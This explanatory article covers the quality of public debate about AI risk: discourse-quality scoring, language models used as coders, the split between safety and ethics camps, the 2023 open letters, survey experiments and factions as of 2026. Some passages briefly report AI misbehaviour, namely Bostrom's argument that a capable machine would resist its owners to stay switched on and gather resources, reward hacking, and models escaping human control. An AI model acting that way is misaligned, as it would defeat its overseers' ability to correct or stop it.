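# The quality of public debate about AI risk and the difficulty of sustaining AI policy discussion

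## What would it mean for debate about AI risk to get worse?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some harms, such as discrimination by hiring software and fraud using cloned voices, already happen, while others are forecasts. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a scheme for sorting public claims about AI, separates two kinds of larger harm. Catastrophic risks would hurt a great many people, often because somebody misuses a powerful system to make weapons or commit serious cybercrime. Existential risks would end the human race, though the term usually also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

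The people who argue about these harms include academic researchers, the companies that build the systems, campaign groups, journalists, legislators and large online communities, and they have more than two sides. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions for the broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices. Those pictured include Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Steve Bannon, the populist strategist. The same person can also express more than one position. Morris finds four stories in American coverage: hype (AI is powerful, fast and good), doom (powerful, fast and dangerous), denial (bad, and weaker than advertised) and normalcy, which is less extreme than the other three. Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, appear under hype for their essays on the good AI will do,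 and under doom because both signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Many people who work on AI policy believe that debate about AI risk has become shallower and more hostile since the 2010s, and that governments lose interest before they act. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) counted at least three extreme positions, which made the debate harder for policymakers to follow than a two-sided one. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that AI safety, once a consensus goal of the industry, had become an ideological fight. Morris, writing in early 2026, calls the American discussion polarized and exaggerated.

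Other critics describe quite different faults, and a debate could fix one of them without fixing the others. Johnston (2026), writing as an advocate in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, objects to aggressive attacks on former employees and public figures who warn about AI, and suspects that industry insiders are amplifying them. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, went to a conference on the dangers of artificial general intelligence as a sceptic and compared it to a service in someone else's church, full of friendly people with unshakable beliefs. Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both neglect the question of who is responsible for AI systems.

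### Five things that "quality" runs together

Discourse quality is the extent to which people in a debate give reasons, answer their opponents, respect them and get facts right. It is separate from how many people take part. For AI risk, it helps to divide discourse quality into five parts: tone, depth of reasoning, response to opponents, accuracy, and continuity over time.

Tone is the easiest aspect of debate to measure. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) collected 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026 and used a language model to label the toxic ones. The model labeled 30.0% of posts as toxic in communities polarized over AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. These figures don't show whether tone worsened over that period. They also measure only manners, so a post that calls its target an idiot can count as toxic even if it gives three sound reasons, and a courteous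 post doesn't count as toxic for giving none.

Depth of reasons means whether people give reasons for their views and whether those reasons support their conclusions. Response to opponents means whether they address what the other side actually argued. A long book can make its own case in detail without addressing the best objection to it. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay, makes a similar criticism of the debate's factions, saying that they sometimes attack one another in public but more often set out their own views without acknowledging any alternative.

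Debate can become less accurate even when everyone stays civil. Morris gives the example of the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, but headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near.

Continuity is whether people carry an argument forward from one year to the next or drop the subject and later start over. Legislators can hold an excellent hearing and then forget it. Continuity matters more in lawmaking than in scholarship because a law often needs a policy window, a short period when attention, a worked-out proposal and political will coincide.

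Scholars of deliberation divide the subject a little differently. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists rationality, interactivity, equality and civility. Rationality, interactivity and civility correspond to depth, response and tone. Equality, the same opportunity for everyone to speak, concerns who takes part, and a debate may well become more equal and ruder at the same time if the new participants arrive angry.

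### The Discourse Quality Index

Political scientists have a standard instrument for measuring some aspects of debate quality, the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the index, basing it on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect accepts its consequences, through argument and without coercion. A coder looks for a demand in each speech (a proposal about what should or should not be done) and scores the relevant parts of the speech in seven categories.

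Participation scores 1, or 0 if the speaker complains of an interruption or a formal decision cuts the speech short. Level of justification scores 0 for no reason, 1 for a reason with no clear link to the demand, 2 for one complete argument and 3 for two or more. Content of justification records whose interests the speaker invokes, with 0 for a particular group, 1 for nobody in particular and 2 for the common good. The common good can mean either the greatest good of the greatest number or help for the worst off.

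Three categories measure respect. The first scores how the speaker talks about the groups the policy would help, with 0 for only negative remarks, 1 for neutral treatment and 2 for at least one positive remark. The second applies the same scale to other people's demands. The third has four levels, depending on whether the speaker ignores counterarguments, mentions them with contempt, mentions them neutrally or grants them some value. In the last category, constructive politics, a speaker scores 0 for offering no compromise, 1 for a compromise that belongs on another agenda and 2 for one that fits the issue under discussion.

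Two of the index's designers tried it on a five-hour House of Commons debate about women's issues in February 1998. Working separately, they agreed on 461 of 504 judgments. None of the 56 speeches they scored contained a compromise.

To see how the scoring works on AI, suppose that a legislature is debating a bill to make companies submit frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to outside testers before release. An opponent has just said that the delay would hand the lead to China. Two invented supporters of the bill reply. The first is rude:

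> Anyone who votes against this bill has either not read it or cannot read. A company with a launch date loses money whenever its testers find a fault, so its own testers will find fewer faults than outsiders would. When a model helps thieves empty bank accounts, the whole country pays, so it gains from a check before release. As for the whimpering about China, the test takes thirty days, and nobody loses a race like this one in thirty days.

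The second is polite:

> I thank colleagues on all sides for a debate that does this chamber credit. Those who would reject the bill have made a thoughtful proposal, and their point about China is valuable. The public has followed this subject with great good sense. I hope we pass the bill.

Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, restate the index as a codebook with rules for doubtful cases. Under those rules the two speeches come out like this:

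| Category | Highest possible | Rude speech | Polite speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Content of justification | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Respect toward groups | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Respect toward demands | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 15 | 8 | 9 |

The empty speech scores one point higher than the rude one. It earns marks for kind words about the rival proposal, the rival argument and the public. Only the rude speaker answers the argument about China, but he or she gets a 1 for the answer because it included a sneer. In the 1998 debate, a member who responded to an objection with "I hear what the hon. Lady says" got a 2.

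The result depends on which categories one adds up, though. Steenbergen and colleagues used only three of the seven in their basic index for the Commons debate: level of justification, any appeal to the common good (yes or no) and respect toward groups. On that index the rude speech scores higher, 5 to 2. They left out respect toward demands, meaning how speakers treat rival proposals, because they could code it for only some speeches. In the nine speeches with a full set of codes, it tended to be lower when the other scores were higher. Nine speeches is very few, and they wondered whether the combative style of British party politics explained the pattern. Still, anyone who wants to show that debate about AI has declined should report the categories separately, because a steady total could hide a decline in reasoning offset by a rise in courtesy.

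Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that their coders do not judge sincerity, humour, tone of voice or the substance of an argument, or count people who were excluded from the debate. They also chose not to score politeness itself, because institutions often require it, and it is then weak evidence of real respect. Because coders do not judge substance, the scores do not measure accuracy. If the imaginary bill required a two-year test, the rude speaker's claim of thirty days would be false, but the scores would stay the same. The scores also do not measure continuity, because coders score each speech separately.

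The rule about demands is a particular problem for AI, because much of the argument about AI risk makes no demand. A researcher who argues at length that future models will (or won't) escape human control, but proposes nothing, gets no score. The index can rank two debates, but it can't be used to tell whether either is good enough because, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, research on deliberation has not produced threshold values for high and low quality.

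### Language models as coders

Hand coding is slow, so researchers now use language models for much of it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 391 three-person groups argue by text about American policies such as work requirements for Medicaid. Before the discussion, some participants talked through their views with a chatbot, some reflected alone in writing, and some watched an unrelated video. A language model then scored more than 10,000 messages with a lightly adapted DQI. The chatbot groups scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the video groups.

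The researchers also had people score 108 of the messages. The model's total scores correlated fairly well with the human ones (0.70), as did its scores for level of justification (0.74). The correlation for respect toward groups was 0.05, probably because most messages got the same neutral code, which left little variation to match.

Shizgal and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They had six language models apply the index to 100 transcripts of committee meetings in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the models was 0.60 for respect toward groups and 0.08 for level of justification. The other study measured agreement with people instead. Length may also matter, because a chat message often holds a single argument, whereas the Knesset segments ran to as many as 1,500 words and included several speakers. Legislative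 hearings on AI look much more like the Knesset segments. If models were used to track how well legislators justify their demands, people would need to check the scores by hand before relying on any trend.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a study of debates written by language models, shows two more problems. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, rated the justification in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while two models from other companies gave the same debates an average of 1.95. Those two models also rated monologues slightly higher than debates on justification, at 2.15, so a high justification score is not evidence that participants listened to each other.

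### The warning of 2020

The idea that discussion of AI could itself go wrong is older than most of the current debate. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is mostly about technical research that might help prevent human extinction, but it also lists social conditions that would make an AI disaster more likely, such as unsafe races between developers. Another of these conditions is "discourse impairment", in which people and institutions fail to assess and address existential risk together because they have trouble communicating about it.

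Critch and Krueger described four ways that debate about AI risk could get worse. The first is alarmism, where people raise too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable and listeners stop paying attention, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. The second is politicization, where arguments about existential safety become tied to political ideologies, as has happened with climate change. The third is secrecy, where researchers come to see sharing information about the risk as dangerous in itself and work together less. The fourth is association with science fiction. If planning for safer AI reminds people of exciting films, they may take it less seriously than they should. Critch and Krueger offered all four as possibilities, drawing on precedents from outside AI, especially climate science.

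Politicization can produce two kinds of polarization. Issue polarization is growing disagreement between groups about policy, while affective polarization is growing dislike between groups, whatever policies they favour. Two parties could loathe each other while both favouring outside testing of AI models, or argue amicably while wanting opposite laws. Party leaders can increase either kind through elite cues, the signals their followers use to form a view of an unfamiliar issue. Affective polarization damages the tone of debate almost by definition. Issue polarization need not lower the quality of debate, and there is weak evidence that disagreement helps. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the share of off-topic messages was about six percentage points higher in groups whose members all leaned the same way than in groups with both sides present. Groups were not randomly assigned to be one-sided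 or mixed, so the difference may have other causes.

Fear of speaking is central to Critch and Krueger's advice on prevention, although it is not on their list of routes. They wanted somebody to monitor whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their honest views to each other and to the public, and whether public and expert opinion on the risks agree. They cited work suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers did the same, the transcripts might look calm and well reasoned, and a coder could not score the views they withheld.

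## How did an argument among specialists turn into rival camps?

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what could happen if people built a machine far cleverer than themselves. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine might pursue almost any goal, including a silly one. Staying switched on and gathering resources would help the machine reach its goal, whatever it was, so the machine would have a reason to resist its owners, who might get only one chance to choose the goal correctly.

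Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the argument about AI risk to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list whose members looked forward to superhuman machines. One member, a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote around 1998 that people should build such machines as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to make them friendly, but he never found an answer that satisfied him, and he is now the best-known advocate of stopping their development.

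The belief that debate about AI has declined assumes that it was once good, and the best evidence that it was comes from this small community. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute. Over the following years he came to take the risk seriously, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy made it an official cause. This suggests a healthy debate, because an opponent engaged with the arguments in public and then changed his mind. However, Justen works for an organization that Coefficient Giving funds, and communities tend to remember the people they persuaded better than those who read the same arguments and were not persuaded.

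### Polite meetings and public quarrels

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with no journalists present. An open letter that month called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the founders of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun among the signers. LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook at the time, later became a prominent opponent of extinction warnings. Two years later the institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar in California, where participants drew up a list of 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. The principles cover personal privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons, as well as catastrophic risk and self-improving machines.

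Outside the meetings the argument was cruder. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon". *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a page from the Cambridge research centre CSER, includes a longer quotation in which he also suggested national or international regulation. He supported this with a story about a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, but can't. On the Discourse Quality Index, that is a demand only loosely connected to its reason. The headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, included the demon comparison but not the suggestion of regulation.

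Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in February 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the line at a conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he added that he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

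Ng had an argument behind the joke. Translation programs had by then been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Ng concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Anyone could test that argument against later systems, which have weakened it a great deal. But when the interviewer asked about sentient machines in 40 years, Ng did not answer, as the interviewer pointed out to readers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later replied that AI companies were more like people planning to move the human race to Mars without working out what anyone would breathe there. That reply at least addresses Ng's claim that it was too early to do useful work.

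The quarrel between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in July 2017 had less substance, and neither man addressed the other's reasons. Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said on a live video that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". Musk answered on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

So the early period had both courteous, careful exchanges and empty public ones, and people who remember it fondly may be remembering the meetings, which were small and whose organizers chose who came. If the same few hundred specialists are still polite to each other in private, but millions of other people have joined the debate, the average tone can fall because the participants have changed (a composition effect), even if nobody behaves worse.

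### Thirty years of the New York Times

Newspapers provide a better record than memory. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched every New York Times article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence, AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and rated, on five-point scales, whether it was really about AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked, from a fixed list, any hopes and concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or loss of control.

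Coverage shrank after 1987, when the field went into a slump known as an AI winter. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and climbed steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, but some fears grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s, and worry about jobs rose sharply, while complaints that the field was making no progress became less common. Fast and Horvitz then trained a classifier on the loss-of-control paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise.

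The figures for loss of control are based on only 231 mentions in three decades. A paragraph also counted as a mention if just one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted did not express that concern. The general trend is probably right, since it also appeared on Reddit.

Critch and Krueger feared that people would associate AI risk with science fiction. In the study, the keyword "science fiction" was most strongly linked with AI articles in the early 1990s and less so later, although "doomsday" was among the typical keywords for 2010 to 2015. So alarm was growing in the coverage years before ChatGPT, though the coverage stayed mostly optimistic. Nobody rated the reasoning in the articles, so we can't use the study to judge whether the arguments of those years were good.

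### Present harms and long-term risk

By the mid-2010s, two research communities had formed around the dangers of AI, but they disagreed about what those dangers were. One, usually called AI safety, turned the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into engineering problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, listed five, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. The other community, usually called AI ethics, grew out of work on biased software, such as programs that courts used to predict who would reoffend.

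Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that when a system fails, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame a society whose inequalities the system copies and enlarges. Suppose a hiring program rejects women. A safety researcher might say that "pick people like those we hired before" was the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would also want to know why the company had hired so few women, who profits from the program, and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

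These two accounts don't contradict each other, but resentment built up early. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in the journal Nature that fears about the distant future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Ng had made a similar point in 2015, when he called job losses a bigger worry than evil machines.

In December 2020, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Gebru and several colleagues had written a paper about the dangers of ever-larger language models, including bias and energy use. Managers wanted her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and most people in her field agreed. The episode helps explain why ethics researchers later reacted so badly to warnings from company executives.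 *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that these researchers complain, among other things, that companies punished people for raising present harms and now invest heavily in the safety camp's concerns.

### The two letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause was not enough, and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the letter.

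Many ethics researchers attacked the letter even though it demanded that the industry slow down. They said it focused too much on speculative dangers and too little on harms that the same companies were already causing.

The 30 May statement on extinction made matters worse, because this time the executives did sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had made modern AI possible. The safety camp took this as proof that the worry had become respectable, while its critics thought it looked like marketing. Bristow and colleagues list what a company may gain from talk of extinction: its product sounds powerful, investors and recruits take an interest, regulators turn to it for advice, and discussion moves away from copyright and surveillance. These possible gains don't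 establish whether the executives were sincere or whether the warning was correct.

In June an editorial in Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence we should need before we start looking into it. People already treat nuclear power stations this way. Müller and Spielkamp object to taking that reasoning further. They say that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by all the people who might ever live, the product outweighs anything that affects only the living, so human rights today will always come second. Their objection works well against a strict calculation over trillions of future people, but less well against the modest rule in *Big bang, low bar*, which calls only for investigation, or against people who expect the disaster within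 their own lifetimes.

A second backlash came from technology investors and programmers who wanted AI sooner. They dismissed the extinction warnings as fantasy, and some treated concern about bias as an attempt to impose a minority's morals. Fortune quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can" and warned that regulation could create a cartel of approved companies. Some ethics researchers shared his concern about a cartel.

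### Is the split a false binary?

Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is a caricature that does damage when people believe it. They first object to calling discrimination "near-term" when it will be around for a long time, and to calling loss of control "long-term" if it could happen within ten years. They also argue that calling only one camp "ethics" ignores that concern for future people is a moral view too, and that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest is not a safety matter for the person arrested. Axios made a related point in 2024 by comparing "AI safety" with "election integrity", a phrase everyone supports but defines differently.

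They also point out that people in both camps distrust the companies, want regulation and impact assessments, and support many of the same proposals. Many people fit neither stereotype. Views on open-source models, on whether machines can be intelligent, and on whether anyone can steer technology at all don't match the split between the camps, and neither does party politics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* rejects both framings, arguing that neither describes harm in poorer countries well. One of its examples is Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were a serious problem even before language models.

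The dangers may be linked. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present-day AI could raise the risk of extinction, even if no machine goes rogue, by making societies worse at handling other threats. Müller and Spielkamp, from the ethics side, describe much the same process, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and nobody can then deal with a threat to everyone.

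Bristow and colleagues attribute only part of the disagreement to wording. They suspect that much of it comes from one factual question, whether AI systems could escape human control in the foreseeable future. Most safety researchers think they could, while most ethics researchers consider the chance negligible. The groups also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to count everybody's interests equally, including those of people not yet born, while ethics researchers give priority to whoever is worst off now. Ethics researchers also complain that safety researchers dismissed their work as "pet issues", and safety researchers complain that critics called theirs a religion or a fetish instead of rebutting it.

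Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their paper's references, partly to protect individuals, and thanked the people who had commented on the draft without naming them, because the subject was too sensitive. Critch and Krueger had wanted somebody to monitor whether researchers felt free to speak, and apparently even people who helped with the Bristow paper's attempt at peacemaking needed anonymity.

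The division appears to be real, at least in the research literature. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 609, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, so much of the contact would end if a few dozen well-connected people lost interest.

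The 83.1% figure should be read with some care, because researchers in neighbouring specialties often don't write papers together, and Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomly shuffled versions of itself, not with another pair of fields. Their tables also show that 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both sides. This fits badly with the idea of two completely separate camps, although it doesn't mean that half the field is well versed in both sides, since the 51% would include a fairness specialist who once wrote about robustness.

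### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The critics' main reply to the call for peace is that attention and money are limited, so the two agendas compete whether or not their supporters get along. Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to safety research. They accept that safety research and accountability work could inform each other in theory, but argue that the contest is inherently unfair because someone who ranks extinction above every other harm can't also treat present harms as equally important.

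In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of this causal claim. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain), and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines with short summaries about extinction, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style constant. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

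The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. The first test took place in February 2024 for the two capability questions and in May for the other two. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
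| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction talk distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the lower three rows should be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, though the result just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger repeat in June did not reproduce it. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of doing so.

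This is good evidence against one form of the distraction claim, that hearing about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or fraud. It fits with a 2025 study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work partly for groups that campaign on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that warnings of extinction mobilize the public less than warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health. A message that moves people less than the others is unlikely to be displacing them.

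Most of the critics, however, were talking about regulators, editors and funders. An experiment of this kind gives a participant five extra headlines to read, but a newspaper that runs a story about extinction has to leave out another story, and a ministry that hires ten specialists in loss of control has ten fewer posts for anything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effect on institutions an open question, citing work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues on harms that influential governance agendas overlook.

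The evidence from institutions after the 2023 letters is mixed on whether warnings of extinction drew attention away from other concerns about AI. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt at length with discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an ethics group, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November concerned catastrophic dangers, and only one concerned democracy, rights and fairness. Nobody knows what the order, the grant or the summit would have looked like without the extinction statement. The warnings may have drawn attention to AI as a whole and made more room for every complaint about it, or the critics may be right that ethics groups would otherwise have got more.

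### From claims to motives

As the camps grew, their members gave each other short names. A "doomer" expects AI to end in catastrophe. The word had reached mainstream news by September 2025, when Kaste (2025) used it in an NPR report about Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A "decel", short for decelerationist, wants to slow AI development. An "AI bro" is an enthusiast, and the term suggests a young man with something to sell.

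Supporters of effective accelerationism chose the name "e/acc" themselves. It started on Twitter in late 2022 with an anonymous account, BasedBeffJezos, whose owner argued from physics that the universe favours civilizations that use ever more energy. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" as a critical label, from the initials of seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some who use the term trace all seven back to eugenics.

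These labels started as rough descriptions of a view, but in an argument they quickly become explanations of why someone holds it: the doomer is frightened, the bro wants to get rich, and the longtermist has inherited an ugly ideology. Once listeners have such an explanation, they may feel that the view no longer needs an answer. But the claim that nobody has a reliable way to control a machine smarter than its makers, for example, is true or false regardless of why its supporters believe it.

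Motives matter when a speaker asks to be trusted. If the head of a company says that its next model could be dangerous and that outsiders can't see the evidence, it is sensible to ask what he or she gains by saying so. That question matters much less if the company publishes an experiment that others can repeat.

Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, published in the New York Times as *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, show how easily criticism of an argument gets mixed with criticism of the people who make it. They set out to "decode the motives" of people they call doomsayers, reformers and warriors. They give one direct argument against the doomsayers, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects we will see existential dangers coming and have time to change course. But the same passage mentions Musk's reported opinions about who should have children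 and who should vote. One reader commented that this looked like an attempt to discredit a concern by association, and it is hard to disagree. Bristow and colleagues recommend separating a general idea, such as making AI safe, from a particular group's version of it, so that critics can reject the version and keep the idea.

Psychologists have begun to study moralization, the process by which a preference turns into a matter of right and wrong, which would make this harder. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose using it. Among those who did, most said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. A single factor best explained attitudes to all four uses, which the researchers take as a sign that the moral intuition comes first and the reasons later. A later version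 of the preprint added an analysis of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. It found that AI was slightly more moralized than vaccines or genetically modified food, and that its moralization jumped within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

Such people would be hard to persuade with evidence about benefits, but they are not necessarily unreasonable. Someone who thinks that a company stole artists' work to train its image generator has no reason to change their mind on learning that the pictures are beautiful. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) presented the research to general readers in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*. In a follow-up essay, she grants that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether this one is. The main finding also concerns only opponents. To learn whether only one side moralizes the issue, researchers would have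 to ask enthusiasts whether they would stay enthusiastic if AI proved harmful. And attitudes to chatbots or AI art differ from attitudes to extinction, so the preprint can't explain the whole quarrel.

### The factions in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 the argument had at least six recognizable groups. The table starts from Justen's map of late 2025, but it splits the safety camp in two because members of that camp disagree bitterly over whether a company like Anthropic is a hypocrite or the cautious builder the world needs. It also includes the "normal technology" view, which Justen considers too loosely organized to be a tribe. The middle column is meant to state each position as its members might.

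| Group | What its members believe | People associated with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, against building | Nobody knows how to control a machine smarter than humans, so nobody should build one until somebody does. | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares |
| Safety, through careful building | Powerful AI is coming anyway. Cautious developers at the front can do the necessary research, set standards and warn governments. | Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky |
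| Ethics and accountability | AI already harms workers, minorities and the environment. The companies responsible should answer for it under democratic rules. | Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Meredith Whittaker |
| Accelerationists and the "Tech Right" | AI will cure diseases and make people richer. Delay costs lives, and heavy regulation protects big companies from small ones. | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |
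| Populist right | A few technology companies should not be free to take people's jobs, endanger their children or undermine family and faith. | Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley |
| AI as normal technology | AI matters as electricity did. It will spread gradually, and institutions can adapt to it without planning for a superintelligence. | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

Nearly everyone in Washington worries about China, so that worry does not define a group. People who want to restrict chip exports and people who want to sell more chips both say their policy will beat China.

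The groups' alliances change with the issue, and they don't line up from most to least worried. In July 2025 Bannon and Hawley joined the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren to defeat a measure that would have punished states for regulating AI. The safety and ethics camps both want outside checks on AI companies but feel differently about the products. Justen observes that many people in the ethics camp now dislike using AI at all, while the typical safety advocate still enjoys riding in a driverless taxi.

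## Has the debate got worse since 2022?

Nobody knows whether debate about AI risk as a whole has got worse since 2022, because nobody has scored its quality from year to year. Several groups of researchers have measured parts of it, mostly by comparing the months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Online communities that argue about AI became somewhat ruder in 2024 and also grew enormously. Warnings about AI became much more common in the news. Specialists shifted their attention toward dangers that people can demonstrate on existing systems.

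### Tone on Reddit

The best evidence on tone is *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the November 2026 study that found 30.0% of posts were toxic in communities devoted to the conflict over AI, compared with 4.4% in general ones. It also calculated the rates by year and by month.

The study covered 21 Reddit communities that exist to support AI, oppose it or argue about it. Fifteen were against AI, four were for it and two were mixed. For comparison, it also covered four large general communities, including those for ChatGPT and OpenAI. The initial dataset contained every post from ChatGPT's release to 15 June 2026, 931,640 in all. Removing deleted posts and posts with fewer than five words of text left about 336,000. Nearly half of the original posts from the 21 communities had no text below the title, presumably because many were pictures or links, so the results leave out many memes.

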